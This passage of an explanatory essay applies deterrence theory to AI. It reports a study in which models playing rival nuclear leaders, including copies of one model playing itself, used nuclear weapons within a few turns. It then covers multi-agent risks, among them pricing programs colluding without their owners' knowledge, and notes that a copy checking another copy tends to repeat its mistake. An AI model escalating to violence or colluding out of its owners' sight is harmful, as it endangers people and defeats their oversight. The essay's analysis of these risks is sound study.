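*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports how AI models behaved when they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. In some games, a model played against a copy of itself.

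| Model playing itself | Credibility of its threats | First nuclear use | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of Claude escalated quickly, although deterrence theory suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats should leave each other alone. The paper concludes that credible threats can encourage aggression as well as restraint. The results in the table only weakly support this, because the model with the least credible threats used nuclear weapons soonest. The models also had nothing real to lose. Still, the games show that models trained on a great deal of human writing about nuclear war did not reliably behave as cautiously as Waltz expected governments to.

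AI systems can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, like two self-driving cars that follow different rules for giving way. Systems with different goals may conflict. They may also collude, as when pricing programs keep prices high without their owners' knowledge. No single authority controls the outcome in any of these cases, even if each owner controls its own system.

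Counting AI systems is harder than counting states, because many may be copies of one model, and copies may fail together. As with nuclear accidents, failures that share a cause happen less often than independent ones, but several happen at once. This makes them worse than independent failures if a catastrophe would take many copies acting together, but not if a single copy could cause one. A shared flaw also makes mistakes harder to catch, because a second copy checking the first is likely to make the same mistake.
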